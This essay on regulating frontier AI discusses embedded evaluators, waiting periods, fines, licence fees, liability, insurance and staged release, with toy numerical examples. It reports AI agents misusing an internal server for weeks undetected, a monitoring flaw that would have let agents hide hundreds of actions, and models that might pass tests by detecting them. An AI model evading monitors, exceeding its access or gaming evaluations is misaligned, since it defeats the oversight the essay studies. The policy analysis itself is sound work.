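Tests before release usually examine a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, no test of a model will reveal that the company's monitoring misses some uses of it.

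Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company, ideally for as long as it develops advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He points to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made the same promise on 12 September.

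Evaluators who stay at a company are more likely to notice a problem than those who visit briefly. OpenAI's agents misused an internal server for nearly ten weeks before the company's monitoring raised an alert. If resident evaluators had a 10 percent chance of noticing such a problem each week, they would have a 65 percent chance of finding it within ten weeks. At the same rate, evaluators who visited for two working days would have about a 4 percent chance. Either group would also have to recognise what they saw, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do.

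Inside access has already exposed weaknesses. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

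Evaluators also need enough people and time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had two days on site at first and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

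Anthropic has come closer to its September promise than OpenAI has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, on narrower terms.

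| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
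| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment still under negotiation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

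In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices, although that was the main purpose of embedding them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes another critic, Sydney Von Arx, who says none of them can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem quietly would have good reason not to contact the team.

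OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The agreements may well satisfy the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports one useful protection: Apollo is allowed to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers can at least learn which questions it could not answer.

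The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will fund an evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. A legislature could require all of these and have a public body choose the evaluators. Even then, the evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns. A regulator with the power to stop a training run would give the company a reason to act on the findings.

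### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Evaluators can report what a company does with an unreleased model, but someone still has to decide what the company may do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on capability gains that outpace safety. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as release. The law would therefore apply before release, when most of OpenAI's known incidents began.

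The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

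Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is again exempt. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario is the source of several of Gan's assumptions.

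| Measure | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All the estimates are very uncertain. The first row is also based on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a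 critical level of capability, in which case six waits would add at most 84 days.

A waiting period is easier for inspectors to verify than a requirement to prove safety. They need to know when training ended, which model the researchers used, and what the work was for. They can check the first two in company records, and the company can block its capability researchers from using the new model until the wait is over. The purpose of the work is harder to establish, because a model that speeds up safety experiments may find methods that speed up all experiments. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

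Tech Trenches says nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the training delay, since nobody saw the original schedule. But it concedes that the delay is probably real, because the company disclosed one in its share prospectus in October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Regulators could extend this deterrent by requiring executives to certify dates and uses, with personal legal penalties for lying, though this would not catch a determined liar.

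A waiting period corresponds to the "research lag" in Gan's takeoff model, where such a lag can raise global risk if a foreign rival keeps racing. Amodei would pair the wait with chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres. The wait is more valuable if the developer uses it for safety research. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and will move more than 100 others.

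### Fines and broken promises

A fine that grows with the violation still has some deterrent effect on a developer that has already broken the rule. Such a fine suits a waiting period well because early use can be measured as the number of days multiplied by the computing power used, whereas a ban on systems with a forbidden trait has no comparable measure. A developer that started two days early by mistake would owe far less than one that ignored the wait.

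A legislature that uses fines must still decide which conduct to punish, and it may choose badly if it doesn't know how dangerous that conduct is. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) examine this problem with a model of a race between developers. A careless developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who tie share it.

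When the prize is large compared with running costs, two careless developers earn (1 − *p*)*s* times as much per month as two safe ones. Carelessness is therefore the better choice for the group if

*p* < 1 − 1/*s*

Against a safe developer, a careless one takes the whole prize, so carelessness can spread even where it harms the group. If developers copy whoever does better, safety spreads without a rule only if

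*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, a penalty is useful when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety anyway. Below 33 percent, penalizing all risk-taking is over-regulation because it slows development that was worth the risk.

These thresholds count only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also caused bystanders losses worth nine times the prize, the lower threshold would fall from 33 to 3.3 percent. For a possible catastrophe, the threshold would be close to zero, and over-regulation in this sense would hardly be a concern. The model is more relevant to ordinary products than to catastrophic risks.

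Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to sign a binding promise to act safely, and punishing only those who sign and then break it. They find that this produces good outcomes throughout the short races they model. The legislature doesn't have to know *p*, and an inspector needs to check only whether signatories are keeping to the terms they accepted.

The most careless developer may not sign, so signing has to bring some benefit, such as access to government contracts. Punishing broken promises can also discourage companies from making useful ones. Under such a scheme, OpenAI might have owed a penalty for giving its assessors less than "employee-like access", but Altman might then have promised less in September. A modest promise that a company keeps can still be worth more than an ambitious one it abandons after two months.

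### Licences that unsafe developers would refuse

A regulator can also get some use out of a poor test by making developers bet on the result. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safe model passes 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one 40 percent of the time. If the test is free, every developer applies, and 40 percent of the dangerous models get a licence.

Now suppose that a licence is worth 100 to any developer and that each applicant pays 60, which it does not get back if it fails. A developer expects to gain

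chance of passing × value of the licence − fee

For a safe model this is 90 − 60 = 30, so the developer applies. For a dangerous one it is 40 − 60 = −20, so a developer that knows its model is dangerous does not apply. Any fee between 40 and 90 has this effect. The regulator excludes all the dangerous models, even though its test misses 40 percent of them, because it uses the developers' own knowledge as well as the test.

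The arrangement fails if carelessness is profitable enough. If a licence were worth 225 to the careless developer, perhaps because it spends less on safety, its expected winnings would be 90, and any fee high enough to deter it would also deter the safe developer. The regulator also has to prevent repeated attempts, since a dangerous model would pass at least one of five independent tests 92 percent of the time. If dangerous models detect that they are being tested and pass as often as safe ones, no fee can separate their developers.

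A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will still pay the fee. This may be the usual case with advanced AI, because developers often discover a model's dangers only once it is in use. A small company with a safe model may also be unable to risk the money. Charging more for wider releases would help such a company, which could start with a cheap licence for a few customers and pay more once it had evidence that its model was safe. A developer that declines a licence can still use its model internally unless another rule prevents it.

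### Liability and insurance

Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, so nobody has to predict which models will cause it. thezvi quotes Amodei's view that AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that a company that obeys them should still be responsible for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

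Under a duty of care, a court has to decide after an accident whether the developer took reasonable precautions. This is also hard to verify, because experts who cannot agree on how to test a model will probably disagree about which precautions were reasonable. Strict liability avoids the question by making the developer pay whether or not it was careless. The victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult if an attacker used several models or an altered copy of an open one. Strict liability also makes careful developers pay for accidents they could not have prevented, so it may push some users to suppliers beyond the court's reach.

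Neither kind of liability gives a company much reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and precautions that cost 4 would halve that chance. The precautions would reduce society's expected loss by 10. But a developer with assets of 100 can lose only 100, so they would reduce its own expected loss by only 1, and it would not take them.

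Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer that has to cover the whole loss would charge at least 20 without the precautions and 10 with them, so the developer would save 10 by spending 4. The insurer has to inspect the precautions, and its inspectors make mistakes too. As with fines, errors of both kinds shrink the developer's reward, to

10 × (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

The precautions remain worthwhile for the developer as long as the two error rates add up to less than 60 percent. But if the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the developer saves nothing by being careful and loses even the small incentive it had without insurance.

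Insurance therefore reduces harm when developers must buy it, when it covers much more than they own, and when safer developers pay noticeably less. Insurers may soon be able to charge safer developers less to cover ordinary data leaks and faulty products, because these happen often enough for insurers to learn from claims. AI catastrophes have no claims history, and one would bankrupt both the insurer and the developer. For catastrophes, insurance can at most pay for inspections, so legislators need rules that apply before harm occurs.

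### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the damage from a false pass. The developer gives the model to a small group first, watches what happens, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The first group can be people who will use the model for protection, as in Project Glasswing. Waiting hurts the developer commercially. Amodei says Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June.

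Suppose a model causes harm once in 1,000 uses, and the developer widens access in stages of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and finally 1 million uses. The developer stops at the end of a stage if its monitoring has found any harm. If the developer instead released the model to everyone at once, the model would cause about 1,111 harms over the same total of 1,111,000 uses.

| Share of harms that monitoring detects | Expected harms with staged release |
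|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 43 |
| None | 1,111 |

Even monitoring that catches only one harm in ten prevents 96 percent of the damage, because the number of harms grows with each stage, which raises the chance of noticing one. This is much better than a single test, which has to find the problem before anyone uses the model.

Staged deployment works much less well if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, or if a model behaves well until many people depend on it. It also assumes that the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are published. An open-weight developer could still offer its model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. Internal use should count as the first stage, since that is when a developer first gives a model real work.

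Legislators can also introduce the rules in stages. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that Anthropic first supported laws that only required disclosure, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. He now wants mandatory outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. He accepts that more powerful systems may need stricter rules.

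Illinois's audit requirement starts only in 2028, which gives auditors time to prepare. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing and has defined four levels of assurance. A legislature could require a low level at first and a higher one once enough auditors can provide it.

It could also tie the standard to the measured accuracy of inspections. In the earlier example with a fixed penalty, where inspection probability times the fine was 10, every firm complied up to a stringency of about 0.67 if both error rates were 40 percent. That limit rises to 2 if both rates fall to 20 percent, and to 3 if they fall to 5 percent. A government that set the standard at 3 while error rates were still 40 percent would get widespread disobedience. If it kept the standard at 0.67 after inspections improved, it would miss the chance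 to enforce a stricter one.

Expiry dates can apply to approvals or to the rules themselves. If a model's approval expires, the developer has to show that the model is still safe given how people now use it. Mythos 5's successor came five months after it, so an annual renewal would come too late for many models. Approval should also lapse after any major change. If a rule expires, its supporters have to win support for it again, which gets rid of obsolete thresholds but also gives a rich industry a fixed date on which to defeat a useful law. A safer version would require a public review by that date and keep the rule in force until legislators vote to change it.

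### Flexible rules and bright lines

All these designs leave somebody with discretion, and developers can exploit it. Within two months, "employee-like access" was narrowed to a list of approved employees and topics. Mowshowitz doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop an unwilling company from gaming it. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own. A regulator with wide discretion also has to withstand lobbying every time it uses that discretion.

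Supporters of bright lines want a rule that leaves less to negotiate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar answered Amodei's essay by renewing his call to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". In practice, this would not be a bright line, because officials would have to decide which systems are too powerful. The AI Futures Project proposes a more practical rule, a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no values for the thresholds. Lifland thinks disputes over such judgments are unavoidable with today's methods of assessing risk, though he supports giving the government power to block models.

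The objection is strongest where the regulator is weak and the developer knows far more than the regulator does. A cap on research computing gives both sides a number to check. But companies can also get around a numerical cap, by classifying research as customer service or by finding methods that need less computing. A limit that officials cannot change will eventually be too high or too low.

A legislature can combine the two by setting a minimum in the statute and letting the agency tighten it but not loosen it. Amodei's waiting period works this way, since the agency could lengthen it beyond 60 to 90 days. Lobbyists could still keep the agency from lengthening the wait, but they could not persuade it to waive the wait. However, if the agency learned that the wait was pointless, it could not shorten it, and the needless delay would keep doing harm until the legislature acted.

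### The two developers compared

The earlier invented example of a careful and a careless developer shows what a less demanding rule can achieve, though it leaves out the benefits of withheld systems. Each developer supplies 50 units of use, and the careless one causes five times as much harm per unit.

| Rule | Calculation | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 × 50 + 5 × 50 | 300 |
| Full verification of the careful developer: its harm halves, 10 units move | 0.5 × 40 + 5 × 60 | 320 |
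| Lighter rule for the careful developer: its harm falls 30 percent, 2 units move | 0.7 × 48 + 5 × 52 | 293.6 |
| Lighter rule for both: the careless developer's harm also falls 10 percent, none move | 0.7 × 50 + 4.5 × 50 | 260 |

Better verification would not fix the second rule. Even if it eliminated the careful developer's harm, the careless developer's 60 units of use would still cause 300 units of harm. The careless developer accounts for most of the gain in the last row because it causes five-sixths of the harm to begin with, even though the rule barely improves its behaviour.

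The first thing to measure is how much use a rule moves to the careless developer. Full verification would do better than the lighter rule for the careful developer alone if it moved fewer than about 4.1 units of use instead of 10. The lighter rule for both developers is assumed to move none, which is plausible if both bear similar costs. It would lose its advantage over the lighter rule for the careful developer alone if it moved 8.8 units. A regulator could estimate these shifts by tracking where customers go after a rule takes effect in one state or for one type of product.

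It would also need to know how dangerous the careless developer really is. With the other assumptions unchanged, the totals are:

| Careless developer's harm per unit before any rule | No rule | Full verification of one | Lighter rule for one | Lighter rule for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| 1.5 | 125 | 110 | 111.6 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 189.6 | 170 |
| 5 | 300 | 320 | 293.6 | 260 |
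| 10 | 550 | 620 | 553.6 | 485 |

Full verification comes first only if the careless developer causes less harm per unit than the careful one. That can happen when the careful developer's models are far more powerful. For example, a company with excellent procedures and a model that could escape human control may be more dangerous than a sloppy company selling a weak chatbot. In that case, moving customers from the careful company to the sloppy one would reduce harm.

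Total harm under the last rule also depends on whether the careless developer obeys it. If that developer ignores the rule and no use moves, total harm is 285, still lower than under the other two rules. If it ignores the rule and 2 units move, the total is 293.6, the same as if the legislature had regulated only the careful developer. Which of those two rules is better would then depend on the cost of trying to enforce the last rule against the careless developer.
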